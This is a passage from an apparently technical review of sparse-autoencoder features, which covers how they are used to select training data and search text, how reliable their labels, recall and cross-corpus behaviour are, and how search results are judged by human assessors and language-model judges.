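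Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, try to cover many features rather than concentrate on a few. They trained an SAE with 131,072 features on Llama 3.1 8B and counted a feature as present if its strength exceeded 10. Their first algorithm, GreedSelect, goes through the dataset and adds an example if it has at least one feature that the selected set lacks. The second, SimScale, adds an example if it shares less than 80% of the features already in the set. Unlike SDM, neither algorithm has a target, and both weight rare and common features equally.

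Both algorithms start with the longest instructions, so a natural baseline is to simply take the longest ones. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 2 13B on IFEval, which tests whether answers obey instructions that a program can check, such as using a word three times. Accuracy is per instruction, under the more lenient marking.

| Dataset and number of examples | Longest instructions | GreedSelect | SimScale |
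|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 1,000 | 35.37 | 44.89 | 37.41 |
| Alpaca, 3,000 | 43.29 | 43.65 | 42.93 |
| Alpaca, 5,000 | 41.97 | 38.97 | 43.65 |
| WizardLM, 1,000 | 38.61 | 40.05 | 41.33 |
| WizardLM, 3,000 | 45.08 | 50.96 | 44.24 |
| WizardLM, 5,000 | 47.72 | 48.20 | 48.44 |

The feature methods usually score higher, but often only slightly. The largest lead is doubtful, because GreedSelect scores 37.53 with 1,000 Alpaca examples in another comparison in the same paper. The result for 3,000 WizardLM examples is more impressive, since training on the full dataset of 70,000 gave only a slightly higher score, 52.04. These comparisons don't include randomly chosen examples.

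On AlpacaEval, with a correction for the judge's preference for long answers, GreedSelect won 22.8% of comparisons, and the best of the three other selection methods won 9.6%. This gap is much larger than the one on IFEval, but the three methods did not include selecting the longest instructions.

Length makes it harder to tell what the features add. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between the length of a text and the number of features active in it. They think this explains why training on the longest answers works so well, because long answers contain more to learn. But the number of active features may be little more than an indirect measure of length. Comparing subsets with the same distribution of lengths would show whether covering more features helps independently of length.

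Yang and colleagues also repeated the selection with an SAE for a Gemma model and got similar scores. This suggests that the method doesn't depend much on which features an SAE has learned, so people may be able to use whatever SAE is available. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the related point that SAEs trained on all or part of the same data can behave alike without having learned the same features.

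*Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) combines coverage and frequency. It trains an SAE on image embeddings and scores images both for covering common features and for containing rare ones.

### Selecting without an SAE

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron-Aware Data Selection in Instruction Tuning for Large Language Models*, got good results without an SAE or any labels. Their method, NAIT, starts with a few examples of the skill the model should learn, such as arithmetic problems. At each layer, it subtracts the activation on the first token from the activation on the last, then finds the direction v_l along which these differences vary most across the examples. A candidate's score is

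s = Σ_l A_l · v_l

where A_l is the candidate's activation at layer l. This resembles the trait directions used to flag training data, but here a high score means that the example stays in.

Llama 2 7B averaged 36.03 over nine tests when trained on a full instruction dataset. Training on only the 10% of the data that NAIT scored highest, using combined directions for five skills, raised the average to 37.20, while a random 10% lowered it to 35.69. SelectIT, which selects data by a model's own uncertainty, reached 37.16, so NAIT's advantage over existing methods is small. The targeting seems to work, because each of the five single-skill selections beat the other four on the test for its own skill. Oddly, the arithmetic selection had a higher average (37.70) than the selection for all five skills.

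*Task-Specific Data Selection for Instruction Tuning via Monosemantic Neuronal Activations* (2025) argues against using raw activations because a single neuron can respond to both academic citations and web requests, making unrelated texts look similar. Its method compares SAE features instead, and reportedly beats existing selection methods on several models and tasks. The advantage is plausible, but NAIT's results mean that successful selection isn't by itself evidence of meaningful features. To measure what an SAE adds, researchers have to replace its features with raw activations and keep the rest of the selection method the same.

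### Controls for features and labels

If training on the selected examples produces a better model, and the gain is larger than chance would explain, that is good evidence that the selection was useful but much weaker evidence about why. The features may have picked out valuable content, or just long texts, a popular format or examples from a cleaner source. Swift and Psounis included the most basic control, randomly chosen examples, as did Chen and colleagues. This control tests whether the selection helped, but not which of these explanations is correct.

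A better control would use random features that are about as common and strong as the chosen ones, and select the same number of examples with a similar distribution of lengths. If models trained on these examples were just as good, the choice of features would not have mattered. Using features from an SAE with random weights would test whether training the SAE mattered.

The main experiments of Yang and colleagues and of Swift and Psounis include neither control. Swift and Psounis came closest in a test that replaced the random fifth feature with the fifth-ranked one. The harmonic mean fell from 4.18 to 3.68, so the random feature did better than the one their formula had chosen. But the difference comes from a change of 0.28 points on AlpacaEval, which is less than one prompt per run. Selecting with only the top feature, and no random one, scored 4.17.

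Shuffling the labels is a useful control only if the labels determine which data is selected, and none of these methods uses labels that way. A developer would be using them that way if they searched for features labelled "step-by-step arithmetic" and kept the examples that activate those features most strongly. The developer could then reassign the labels at random among equally common features, repeat the search and train a second model. If the first model was no better at arithmetic than the second, the labels had not helped. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Swift and Psounis report such an experiment.

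Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) check features in another way. They find features that are often active on a task, intervene on them to see which affect the model's performance, and keep those. They then choose the data that activates the kept features most. This gives a better reason to expect the data to help than activation alone does. But the intervention doesn't check a feature's label, so a feature can pass with a wrong label or none.

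## Whether a feature means what its label says

Selecting training data by features can work without feature labels, because the trained model's performance shows whether the selection helped. Someone who picks a search feature by its label has no such check and relies on five assumptions. If one fails, the search returns irrelevant texts (false hits), leaves out relevant ones (misses), or both.

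| Assumption | Error if it fails |
|---|---|
| The feature responds to one property | False hits from the other properties |
| The feature responds to nearly every instance of that property | Misses |
| The label names that property | Misses if the label is broader than the feature, false hits if it is narrower, both if it is wrong |
| The label still fits in a new corpus | Either or both |
| Several features combine as expected | Misses if one feature goes silent when another property is present, false hits if one strong feature makes up for a missing one |

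Misses are harder to notice than false hits, so a feature can look reliable while finding only a small part of what its label describes.

### Features with no single property

The manual check of 200 features in *SAEVerbalizer* is relevant to both the first and the third assumption. The researchers sampled the features at random from one SAE in Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's set of SAEs for its Gemma 3 models. They read the texts on which each feature was strongest and compared them with the feature's label on Neuronpedia. For 155 features, the texts had no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, 23 had an accurate label and 22 had an inaccurate one.

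These figures come from a single SAE with about 262,000 features, trained on layer 31 of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The check covered 200 features, so allowing only for sampling error, between about 8% and 17% of that SAE's features have a coherent pattern and an accurate label. The share in other SAEs may fall well outside that range. For its main experiments, the team had a language model filter the labels of twelve Gemma Scope 2 SAEs and keep those that were specific and fitted consistent examples. The sizes of the resulting training sets imply that between 5% and 10% of features passed for layer 31, but at least 19% for layer 16 of the same model. The inspected SAE may therefore be one of the poorer ones, and the check is weak evidence about SAEs from other developers, such as the Goodfire SAE that Jiang and colleagues used.

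Searchers don't pick features at random either. In these SAEs, good labels were more common among the low-numbered features, probably because the training method makes the first features do more of the reconstruction. But searchers can't rely on strange labels to identify bad features, because a labelling model that has to summarise ten unrelated texts will usually write something plausible.

*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar check on a different model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B. A language model read ten strong examples for each of 1,000 random features from a standard SAE. It found a stable concept behind at least six of the ten examples for only 17.2% of the features. The test excludes features that merely track a word or spelling, so the remaining 82.8% aren't all incoherent. For instance, one feature in *SAEVerbalizer* responds to words beginning with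 "gu", such as "guarana" and "Gucci". It has a clear pattern and a reasonable label but would fail this test, and few people would want to search for it.

Both results are much worse than the near-perfect fit Templeton and colleagues found at high activation strengths. They rated four features they had chosen as examples, while the later checks sampled features at random.

### Feature absorption

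Feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one, can make an otherwise accurate feature miss a whole category of texts. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) described it in *A is for Absorption*, where they studied first letters because anyone can check whether a word starts with S. One feature seemed to respond to words starting with S, but it did not activate on "short". A separate feature for "short" activated instead, and its decoder column already included the information that the word starts with S.

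The sparsity penalty is lower when the feature for "short" also represents "starts with S". Let s be the direction in the activation that represents "starts with S" and h the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. On the word "short", the activation is s + h. If the SAE has one feature for each direction, both are active with strength 1 and the penalty is 2λ. If the "short" feature instead has the decoder column (s + h)/√2, that feature alone can reconstruct the activation with strength √2, and the penalty is about 1.41λ.

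The first-letter feature now must not activate on "short". An encoder row of s − h achieves this, because it gives 1 on other words starting with S and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". Reconstruction is perfect with or without this gap, so the sparsity penalty favours the version with the gap. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but absorption still helps by freeing one of the K places for another feature.

The same thing can happen whenever one concept implies another. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a mathematics feature that fails to activate on algebra because a more specific algebra feature activates instead.

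Absorption is hard to spot from the examples people use to write and check labels. Activating examples can't include texts that fit the label but don't activate the feature, and a random sample of non-activating texts will rarely contain one. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, and changing the number of features or the sparsity did not remove it.

### How often features miss similar texts

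Absorption requires a general and a specific concept, but features can miss texts for other reasons too. Tian and colleagues measured misses whatever their cause. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on texts similar to those that already activate it. The method has four steps:

1. Collect 15 short texts on which the feature is active, each with ten tokens of context on either side of the activating token.
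2. Show them to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and ask for ten new texts with the same property.
3. Run the new texts through the reader model and the SAE.
4. Count the share of new texts that activate the feature.

For a feature about watermelons, the texts might mention a sorbet recipe or a watermelon-eating competition. The method never uses the feature's label, so a bad label can't cause a low score. Adding automatically written descriptions to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, which the team thinks happened because some descriptions were too general.

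The main test used an SAE with a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features scored well. But of 1,347 features whose labels had scored at least 0.9 on a standard automatic test, 82 (6%) activated on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 (2%) on no more than a fifth. The correlation between label score and sensitivity was only 0.24, so a good label score is weak evidence that a feature will find most of the texts a searcher wants.

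A low score could also mean that the language model had written unsuitable texts. To check this, people compared texts with a feature's original examples. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. At least one rater was also an author, but this probably made little difference because the raters didn't know where each text came from.

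The results from Tian and colleagues describe common features with simple triggers. They dropped features that had fewer than 15 activating examples in two million tokens, and features that often stopped activating when the examples were shortened. Only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they had sampled remained. The shortened texts had about 21 tokens, so a feature that needs a long passage, as a feature for repetitive loops might, would tend to be excluded. People who search for rare or subtle properties depend on rarer features or those with more complex triggers, and the sensitivity of those features is unknown.

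Even for the included features, the scores are probably higher than the recall a searcher would get. Any activation, however weak, counts as a success, while a search usually applies a cut-off or returns only the top-ranked texts. The ten texts may also leave out the cases the feature misses. If a mathematics feature misses only algebra and one of the ten texts is about algebra, it scores 0.9.

Average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew, from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. The decline appeared in all seven types of SAE the team tested, including the Matryoshka design, which is meant to avoid some of the problems of large SAEs. This is compatible with the retrieval benchmark of Jiang and colleagues, where SAEs with more features did better, because a larger SAE covers more concepts even if each feature misses more instances. Jiang and colleagues also added up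 several features for each query, so one feature could find texts that another missed.

### Precision and recall against known truth

*SynthSAEBench* also separates a feature's false hits from its misses, using artificial activations that combine 16,384 known concepts. Some concepts tend to occur together, and two-thirds belong to hierarchies in which a specific concept can occur only with its more general parent, as a golden retriever is always a dog. The researchers trained SAEs with 4,096 features on these activations, matched each feature to the known concept with the closest direction, and calculated the feature's precision and recall for that concept.

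No SAE design did well on both precision and recall. Allowing more features to be active at once raised recall but lowered precision, which fits Tian and colleagues' finding that sensitivity is higher in SAEs with more active features. The best average F1 was about 0.88. If precision and recall were equal, that would mean about one in eight hits was false and about one in eight true cases was missed. Trained probes scored much higher, so the information was in the activations, but the SAEs had failed to separate it.

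The benchmark had four times as many concepts as the SAE had features, which makes the SAE more likely to mix concepts that often occur together. The researchers chose this ratio because they expect real models to have more concepts than any SAE has features. They call the benchmark a lower bound on difficulty because every concept in it is a straight direction, as SAEs assume. This holds for the geometry, but they had to guess how strongly real concepts overlap and correlate, so some of their settings could be harder than reality.

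The benchmark matches features using the true concepts, so it also gives them the equivalent of a perfect label. People running real searches have to choose features by imperfect labels, which adds further errors.

### Labels broader than their features

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested labels by experiment. GPT-5 proposes several explanations of a feature, writes sentences that should activate it if an explanation is right, runs them through the model, and revises the explanation. One feature labeled "English negative contractions using 'n't'" was active on "can't" but not on "won't" or "don't". Like EleutherAI's "stop" feature, it would return correct hits but miss most of these contractions in a corpus.

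That feature came from a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but predicts the output of one part of the model from that part's input, instead of rebuilding the same activation. SAE features have the same problem. One from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B had a label about land-based contexts such as habitats, ecosystems and animals, but in tests it responded mainly to the word "terrestrial" and fragments of it. *SAEVerbalizer* describes another feature, labelled as lasting, enduring or eternal states, for which the most strongly activating token was always "forever". In each case, the labelling model had described the general meaning of the examples, but the feature responded mainly to one word.

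Han and colleagues also measured how often text written from a label activates the feature. For Gemma 2 2B, labels from the standard method scored 0.75 at layer 3 but only 0.28 to 0.36 at three later layers. Labels from their system scored between 0.56 and 0.97. The improvement was much smaller when the task was to predict activations on existing texts, where the standard labels scored 0.64 to 0.70 and the new ones 0.67 to 0.83. A broad label can pass this prediction test because the activating texts do fit it. Writing new texts from the label tests whether other texts that fit it also activate the feature.

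These scores are much lower than the average sensitivities of 0.85 to 0.94 that Tian and colleagues found for the same model. New texts usually activated a feature if they were based on its examples, but often didn't if they were based on its label. This suggests that labels cause more misses than the features themselves do, at least for common features. The comparison is rough, since Han and colleagues tested only ten features per layer and did not apply the same exclusions.

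A more accurate label doesn't make the feature more useful for the original search. Once the feature is labeled "can't", someone looking for contractions knows to choose another feature or add several more. If the SAE has no suitable features, an ordinary text search for "n't" would work better.

### Surface cues

For some properties, a feature may respond to a word that usually accompanies the property rather than the property itself. Wang and colleagues use the example of backtracking, which means giving up on a plan and trying another. Language models often write "wait" when they backtrack. But a text can describe backtracking without that word, as when a traveller finds a road blocked and turns round, and it can use the word for something else, as in a sign that asks visitors to wait by the entrance.

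They tested five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking, planning and causal explanation. A language model wrote 500 passages for each kind. They used 400 of these to find the SAE feature that best separated that kind from the others and from ordinary text, and set the feature's cut-off so that it fired on no more than 5% of a sample of ordinary documents. They then had the language model rewrite each of the remaining 100 passages in two ways, first keeping the reasoning but removing the telltale words, then keeping such words but removing the reasoning.

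Two standard kinds of SAE, which read one token at a time, were compared with new ones that read the average activation over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens. On the original passages, one of the token-level SAEs had the best recall. Without the telltale words, recall for backtracking fell below 5% for both token-level SAEs, while the best chunk-level SAE still found 66%.

The paper also averages two scores over all five kinds of reasoning: recall when the cues are gone, and the share of passages correctly rejected when only the cues remain. The two token-level SAEs scored 46.6% and 25.9%. Both did worse than a feature that never fires, which would score 50% because it would find nothing in the first set and correctly reject everything in the second.

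The test favours the chunk-level SAEs, because the words removed or kept included those that most strongly activated the token-level features, but nobody looked for the chunk-level features' triggers and removed those. All the passages came from a language model, and the test used only one feature from each SAE per kind of reasoning, while a search could combine several. So the gap between the two designs may be smaller in practice. The evidence that the token-level features depended on cue words is more convincing, because they worked on the original passages and failed once those words were removed.

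Taking the maximum over tokens makes this problem worse, because one "wait" is enough for a hit. Wang and colleagues also tried averaging the token-level features within chunks of 128 tokens before taking the maximum. For one of the SAEs, this raised the share of cue-only backtracking passages it rejected by 24 percentage points but lowered recall on the original passages by 31 points.

### The same feature in a different corpus

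A feature that follows a cue works as long as the corpus uses the cue in the usual way. The general problem predates SAEs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied single neurons, and combinations of neurons, in the language model BERT. They collected the sentences that activated each one most strongly in several datasets. The sentences from one dataset often seemed to share a simple concept, but the same neuron seemed to stand for a different concept in another dataset. They attributed this partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the datasets, each of which contains only a narrow selection of possible English sentences.

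A label based on one dataset could mislead someone searching another. Suppose a feature responds to instructions in the imperative. In a collection of recipes, the texts that activate it most strongly would be cooking steps, so a labelling model would probably call it "cooking instructions". In a collection of software manuals, the same feature would return installation steps, and the label would be wrong for almost every hit.

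SAEs were supposed to make this less common by separating unrelated concepts that share a neuron, but they can't prevent it, because the label still depends on the corpus that supplied the examples. The best evidence so far is mixed. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the labels of very common features carried over well to new kinds of text, but relabelling still improved retrieval. Kantamneni and colleagues report a clearer failure, in which a "living room" feature did not work on French text.

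A search can also get worse in a new corpus even if the feature and its label stay the same. A feature that fires on 90% of relevant texts and 2% of irrelevant ones has a precision of about 83% if one text in ten is relevant, but only about 4% if one in 1,000 is. The searcher may then conclude that the label is wrong, although the precision is low because the property is rare. Raising the cut-off would help more than finding another feature.

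The simplest precaution is to read a sample of hits from the new corpus and rewrite the label if it doesn't fit. This corrects false hits, but it won't reveal whether the feature misses a property in the new corpus that it detected in the old one.

### Combining features

A search for old photographs might require both an "old" feature and a "photograph" feature to be active. This works only if the photograph feature stays active when the photograph is old. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this assumption on 200 nouns. They put each noun in the sentence "This is a ..." and recorded which features were active on it. Then they added up to five compatible adjectives before the noun and checked which of those features were still active.

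Adding adjectives to a noun, as in "yellow shovel", typically made between 20% and 60% of the noun's features disappear, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. The share grew with the number of adjectives and often with the depth of the layer. The result held broadly across several models and SAE designs.

Absorption could explain some of the losses, if a feature for old photographs replaced the general one. But Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to reduce absorption, had similar losses. Bolik and colleagues also think interference between overlapping directions is too small to explain the losses. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer. The model may have already used that information and no longer represented it at the one layer the SAE reads.

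These figures may overstate the loss for a searcher. Bolik and colleagues counted a barely active feature the same as a strong one, and the lost features had slightly lower label scores than the ones that stayed. A searcher would more likely choose a strong feature with a good label. Bolik and colleagues also looked only at the noun itself, whereas a search takes a feature's maximum activation over the whole text, so the photograph feature could still fire on another mention. The loss is most likely to affect searches of short texts and searches that require every feature to be active. Rathi and Radford use a rule of this kind when they require two active features per token, though any two of their 600 medical features will do.

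Counting shared features is also a poor way to measure how similar people find two things. Bolik and colleagues compared words by the overlap of their active features, which grouped them into human categories, such as birds, no better than the raw activations did. Within a category, overlap had almost no relation to how typical of the category people considered each item. For example, people think a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, but shared features would not reliably rank the robin above the penguin.

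### When a correlation is enough

One reply is that a feature can be useful for retrieval even if it doesn't mean exactly what its label says, as long as the texts it returns are more relevant than the rest. This is a good defence of methods that compare texts by many features at once, such as a feature index, which uses no labels. The errors of one feature matter little among dozens of others.

Features that are unreliable alone can still be informative in combination. Wang and colleagues have strong evidence for this from the same SAEs that failed the backtracking test, where features depended on the word "wait". They used features to match passages that came from the same document but shared few words. Each correct passage was among 749 candidates, so a random ranking would put it in the top five less than 1% of the time. The better token-level SAE did so 64.1% of the time, and the best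 chunk-level SAE 77.0%. Bolik and colleagues similarly found that web text snippets that shared many features were often about the same subject, such as political conferences, even though the features active on a single noun were unstable.

The reply also works when someone needs only a few examples and reads them before use. The "can't" feature would be good enough for finding ten negative contractions. As Peng and colleagues argue, discovery can also tolerate such errors.

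The reply fails when the conclusion depends on texts the search did not return, such as when someone removes dangerous texts from a corpus. Counts have the same weakness. If one chatbot often writes "can't" and another prefers "won't", counting with the "can't" feature would make the first seem to use more contractions, even if both use the same number. An empty result is the riskiest case, since a developer who finds no backtracking in a set of reasoning traces may have learned only that the model doesn't write "wait".

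A correlation can also disappear without warning when the texts change. A company might choose a feature to flag harmful requests because it worked on last year's chat logs. If the feature activates on a phrase from a popular jailbreak, the number of flagged chats will fall when users change the phrase, even if harmful requests are just as common.

Before relying on a feature for this kind of work, a searcher can test it by adapting Tian and colleagues' method. The searcher or a language model writes a few dozen texts that fit the label, including some without the obvious words and some from each subtopic the searcher cares about. If the feature misses many of them, it is unsuitable on its own. If it catches them all, the searcher still has to estimate its recall on the real corpus by having people judge texts that the feature did not return.

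## How results are checked against human judgement of relevance

Researchers in information retrieval, the field that studies search engines, have long studied how to check what a search has missed. They have standard ways to collect human judgements, measure how well judges agree and estimate recall, the share of relevant items that a search finds. Since 2023 they have also debated whether language models can replace human judges. This matters for feature search because the retrieval benchmark of Jiang and colleagues relies on a model's judgements.

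### Test collections

The standard way to check search results against human judgement is the Cranfield paradigm, which relies on a test collection. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz et al., 2023) describes the three parts of a test collection: a set of documents, a set of topics (information needs), and human judgements of which documents are relevant to which topics. Researchers can then score any new search method on the collection without collecting new judgements.

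TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, describes its search topics in some detail. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, give the example of the query "hubble telescope achievements". The full topic specifies scientific achievements, so a document that covers only the telescope's faults and repairs is not relevant. In the TREC collection they used, the assessors had also written the topics, so they knew what each query meant.

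Assessors can't read every document for every topic, so TREC uses pooling. Each participating system submits a ranked list for each topic, the organisers merge the top results, and the assessors judge only the documents in this pool. For the 50 topics of TREC-8, 129 systems produced a pool of more than 86,000 documents. Judging them took over 700 hours and cost about $15,000.

Even a large pool covers a tiny part of a modern corpus. In the 2019 Deep Learning track, one of the tests Park and colleagues used for their feature index, systems search the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2025) reports that the track's assessors judged about 9,200 passages for 43 questions, or roughly 210 per question.

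Scoring usually treats unjudged documents as irrelevant, which penalises a system that finds relevant documents no earlier system found. Suppose the documents judged for the query "model stuck in a repetitive loop" came from systems that match words and topics, so most of them are texts about loops. A feature search then returns ten texts that actually loop, but the assessors have seen only three of them. Its measured precision is 30%, although its true precision is 100%. Arabzadeh and Clarke note that missing judgements make newer models look worse than they are.

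MS MARCO's original labels have larger gaps, because most questions have only one passage marked as relevant. A system loses points if it ranks an equally good but unmarked passage first. The MS MARCO scores of feature indexes are therefore probably too low, as are those of the systems they are compared with.

The benchmark of Jiang and colleagues avoids this problem, because a language model judged every text for every query.

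### How well human judges agree

Two judges who call nearly everything irrelevant will agree most of the time even if they choose their few relevant texts at random. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of texts on which the judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each gave the same number of "relevant" answers but assigned them at random. The value of κ is 1 when the judges agree on every text and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict.

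Faggioli and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's relevance judgements with those of TREC-8's human assessors on 1,000 topic-document pairs. They chose the pairs so that the assessors had judged the document relevant in half of them.

| | Assessor: relevant | Assessor: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5: relevant | 237 | 48 | 285 |
| GPT-3.5: not relevant | 263 | 452 | 715 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

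The two agree on 237 + 452 = 689 pairs, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.689. Chance agreement is 0.285 × 0.5 + 0.715 × 0.5 = 0.5, so κ is (0.689 − 0.5)/0.5 ≈ 0.38.

GPT-3.5 would do much worse on a rare property. It recognised 47% of the relevant documents and wrongly accepted about 10% of the others. If only 1% of the documents were relevant and these error rates stayed the same, raw agreement would rise to 90%, but κ would fall to 0.07. Only about one in twenty of the documents it accepted would be relevant. Results would be somewhat better on a real corpus, because most of its irrelevant texts are easier to reject than those in the pool, which a search system had ranked highly. Still, κ from a balanced sample is a poor guide to how well a judge can label a rare property.

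People don't agree very well either. The table lists values that Thomas and colleagues and Arabzadeh and Clarke report or collect from earlier work.

| Judges compared | κ |
|---|---|
| Two groups of trained assessors on TREC documents | 0.52 |
| Workers in a controlled lab, with TREC assessors | 0.58 |
| Crowd workers, with TREC assessors | 0.24 to 0.52 |
| Judges of medical search results (the OHSUMED collection) | 0.41 |
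| GPT-3.5 and YouChat in 2023, with TREC assessors | 0.07 to 0.49 |
| GPT-4 with 32 different prompts, with TREC assessors | 0.20 to 0.64 |
| Language-model judges from seven research groups, with human labels on a four-point scale | None above 0.45 |

The rows use different documents and scales, so small differences between them mean little. Individual judges are also inconsistent. In one experiment that Thomas and colleagues cite, judges who saw a document a second time gave it the same label only 52% of the time.

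Disagreement about individual documents often has little effect on which search system comes out ahead. Researchers measure this with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings of the same systems:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

If τ is 0.90, the two rankings put 5% of the pairs in opposite order. On data from an earlier TREC, Voorhees found a τ of about 0.90 between system rankings based on two independent sets of human labels, even though κ between the labels was only 0.52. A strict judge lowers every system's score, and random errors average out over many topics, but errors that consistently favour one kind of system don't.

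### Language models as judges

The best evidence for using language models to judge relevance comes from Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft, who had GPT-4 label 3,000 query-document pairs from TREC using 32 different prompts. With the best prompt, agreement with human labels reached a κ of 0.64, higher than the 0.52 between two groups of trained assessors. Asking the model to rate topicality and trustworthiness before scoring overall relevance raised κ by 0.21 on average, while asking it to imitate several judges lowered κ by 0.13.

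Small changes in wording also mattered. Forty-two paraphrases of the best prompt had κ values between 0.50 and 0.72, with no obvious reason why some did better. But the choice of prompt carried over to new documents. The prompt that did best on half of the pairs beat the simplest prompt on the other half in all 1,000 random splits. Using a few hundred human labels to choose a prompt can therefore make a language-model judge considerably better.

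At Bing, Microsoft's search engine, the team could compare judges' relevance ratings with those of the people who had made the searches. By this standard, GPT-4 was 28% more accurate than typical crowd workers, and Microsoft employees were 24% more accurate. GPT-4 also cost a twentieth as much as the crowd workers. Agreement with searchers is better evidence of usefulness than agreement with TREC's assessors, but outsiders can't check these results because the data and the prompt are private.

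Agreement with human judgement also depends on how the question is asked. Arabzadeh and Clarke had GPT-4o judge passages in five ways, including a yes-or-no answer, a grade, and a choice between two passages. When people had rated one passage as the best available and the other as irrelevant, GPT-4o's choice between the two matched theirs in 91% of cases. When the second passage was acceptable, agreement fell to 71%. Yes-or-no answers failed to separate 77% of these closer pairs because both passages got the same answer. Yes-or-no answers were still good enough to rank whole systems, with a τ of 0.87 to 0.92 against the human ranking.

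That result is reassuring for the yes-or-no judgements of Jiang and colleagues, but some errors of language-model judges are systematic. In three years of the Deep Learning track, UMBRELA, an open tool modelled on Bing's judge, labelled 14,961 documents irrelevant, while people labelled 17,376 irrelevant. Arabzadeh and Clarke also cite an experiment by Alaofi and colleagues in which many models tended to accept passages just because they contained the query's words. In a search for a property, a judge with that bias could accept a text about loops as an example of a loop. This would favour dense embeddings over features, so a model's bias does not necessarily favour feature search.

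Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, object that the high values of τ depend on easy comparisons. For 75 systems at TREC 2024, the rankings based on UMBRELA's judgements and on human judgements had a τ of 0.89. Many of those systems were much worse than the rest, and any reasonable judge would put them near the bottom. Among the top 20 systems, τ was only 0.51, which means that about a quarter of the pairs were in opposite orders in the two rankings. Some of this disagreement may be noise in the human scores, since people had judged only 27 queries.

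The disputed comparison between features and dense embeddings is close. They averaged 0.438 and 0.416 in Jiang and colleagues' benchmark, so a judge that reliably separates good systems from bad ones might still rank these two in the wrong order. Noisy labels can also hide a real difference. Faggioli and colleagues compared every pair of systems from TREC's 2021 Deep Learning track and found a statistically significant difference for 72% of pairs with human labels, but only 65% with labels from GPT-3.5.

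According to *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026), a large comparison found that language-model and reference labels ranked systems similarly overall, but less so on individual topics. On Brazilian Portuguese collections, the two kinds of labels gave similar rankings for scores such as nDCG@10, but not for precision or recall in the first ten results. When a model judges a benchmark, the average scores are therefore more trustworthy than the scores for single queries, including the large gain that Jiang and colleagues report for repetitive responses.

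Nearly all this evidence concerns whether a document helps with a topic. Faggioli and colleagues pointed out that relevance can also depend on style, and that nobody yet knew how well language models judge such properties. A model might be good at telling whether a response is in two languages but bad at telling whether it flatters the user. Anyone who uses a model to judge such properties should test it on each one, because a good κ on web search doesn't guarantee a good κ on other tasks.

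### One model in several roles

Feature search often uses language models to label features, choose features for the query, and judge the results. If one model does all three, its mistakes can reinforce one another.

Suppose the same model labels features, picks them for queries and judges the results, and it treats hedging as the use of words like "perhaps" and "may". Given a query for responses that hedge, it picks a feature that it labelled "hedging" because the feature responds to those words. It then accepts texts that contain them and rejects "I'm a cardiologist, so don't take my word on economics". The search gets a high score despite missing a whole form of hedging. An independent judge would have counted the cardiologist's remark as a relevant text that the search missed.

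Clarke and Dietz show that scores can be badly wrong when a search system has access to the judge. Clarke's team entered a run at TREC 2024 designed to exploit automatic judging. They pooled the top results from 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o judge them, and ranked the passages by its judgements. The run came 5th when judged by UMBRELA and 28th when judged by people, even though the team's prompt differed from UMBRELA's.

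They then simulated what would happen if every system reordered its results using UMBRELA's own labels. The systems' scores from human judges improved, so UMBRELA was a good ranker, but it had become useless for measuring the systems. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels. Among the top five, τ between the two rankings was −0.40, which means that seven of the ten pairs were in opposite order.

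Jiang and colleagues' main comparison is much less circular than this simulation, because the judge read each text in full while the search used only feature strengths. Like the feature search, their strongest baseline relied on a language model, which wrote its example phrases. Both methods may therefore have scored better because their interpretation of a property matched the judge's. The plain embedding baselines lacked this possible advantage, which could explain part of their lower scores. The circularity is a bigger problem for the absolute scores than for the comparison with the strongest baseline.

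Using a model from another developer as the judge should help, but only partly. Faggioli and colleagues warn that language models are trained on similar web text and may make similar mistakes. They also describe the best defence of using a model as judge, which is that it can be larger and slower than the search system and have extra information, such as a list of facts that a good answer should contain. They acknowledge that somebody still has to supply that information. If people write the list, they remain part of the evaluation, and if a model compiles it, a search system could do the same.

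People can also check only part of the model's work. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes the aim of using the model's judgements when its confidence is high and giving the rest to people. This saves a lot of labour, but it can't correct mistakes the model makes with high confidence. In the hedging example, the model might wrongly judge, with high confidence, that the cardiologist isn't hedging.

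### Labels, relevance and usefulness

Papers on features often report a human or automatic evaluation without making clear what it tests. Such an evaluation could address any of three questions, and a good result on one doesn't answer the others.

| Question | What the judge needs | What a good result means |
|---|---|---|
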